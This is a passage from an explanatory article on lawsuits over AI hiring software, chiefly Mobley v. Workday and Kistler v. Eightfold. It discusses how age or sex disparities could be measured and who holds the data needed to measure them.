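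The ruling is provisional. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In January 2026 Workday also challenged the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, while the California court where Mobley sued took the opposite one in 2017. On 6 March 2026 the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the case. Bussing describes the order's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

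### The vendor's model and the employer's settings

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that applicants in the group sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used Workday's AI features differently. Some employers can switch the features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a summary of the May order. This variation makes it harder to work out who caused a gap.

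In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, suppose group A is under 40 and group B is over 40. An employer that interviews the top half gets an impact ratio of 0.82, and one that interviews the top tenth gets 0.64, although both use the same scores. The vendor could blame the second employer's strict cut-off, the employer could blame the vendor's uneven scores, and both would be partly right. A third employer might switch the AI off and reject everyone who graduated before 2000, which would create a large age gap unrelated to the vendor's model.

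To separate these causes, an expert would need to know each applicant's age, score and result, as well as the employer's settings at the time. If the impact ratio for older applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when a group of employers switched the AI on, but stayed at 0.90 at similar employers that never used it, that would be good evidence that the AI caused the fall. A single ratio for all rejections on the platform would not be good evidence, because it would mix all three kinds of employer.

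The necessary records may be spread across the vendor and many employers. A vendor can usually describe its model and may store the scores and settings, but each employer knows why it chose those settings and whom it hired. The employers are not defendants in Mobley's case, and some may never have recorded their applicants' ages. A court order that opened only the vendor's files might therefore not provide enough data to measure the gap.

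A lawsuit can examine hiring software more closely than a New York audit does. Mobley's experts can ask for results by job, test more than one explanation and question the people who built the system. But Mobley sued in 2023, and more than three years later the public still has no measurement of how Workday's software affects older applicants. Although the audits are much less informative, an employer has to produce one before it uses a tool, whether or not anyone complains.

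### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026 over the scores it gives employers to help them rank candidates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that the company collects data from social media and other online sources and gives applicants no chance to correct mistakes. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human has read their applications.

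The case rests mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and dispute the reports that companies sell about them. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) identifies the central question as whether Eightfold's "Match Score" is a "consumer report" under that law. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it is not a reporting agency because employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants provide. The two sides therefore disagree about both where the data come from and what the law means.

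A right to see the file would help applicants when the file is wrong. If the software had missed an applicant's nursing licence, for instance, the applicant could have it added and might get a higher score. Such corrections could narrow a gap between groups if mistakes were more common in one of them. For example, software that matches people to online profiles by surname might miss part of the work history of women who changed their names when they married.

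Letting applicants see and dispute their files would not help much when the file is accurate and the model is biased. Suppose a model marks people down for a long break from work, which more women than men have taken. A woman who sees her file will find the break correctly listed and have nothing to dispute. Like a refused borrower, she also won't see anyone else's results.

### Who can measure the gap

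New York's law makes information public, while Mobley's case could give information to one side's lawyers and Kistler's could give it to individual applicants. How much each group can do with its information depends on what information the other groups have.

| | Usually has | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and its scores at many employers | Applicants' race, sex or age, and the final hiring decisions |
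| Employer | Its own settings and hiring decisions | The inner workings of the model, and results at other employers |
| Applicant | Their own application and its result | Other people's results, and sometimes the knowledge that software was involved |
| Auditor | Whatever the employer and vendor supply | A way to check what they left out |

Measuring bias requires the scores or decisions for many people and the group each person belongs to. A vendor could publish its entire source code without revealing any of this data. Employers that have the data might still not know whether a disparity between groups came from the model or from the cut-off they chose.

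The threat of lawsuits also discourages employers from publishing audits. Lawmakers could bar the use of published audits in court, but that would take evidence away from people with good claims. They could instead require employers and vendors to give a regulator the results for each job and the settings they used. The regulator would have the power to investigate and demand more information, as New York State's financial regulator did in the Apple Card case.
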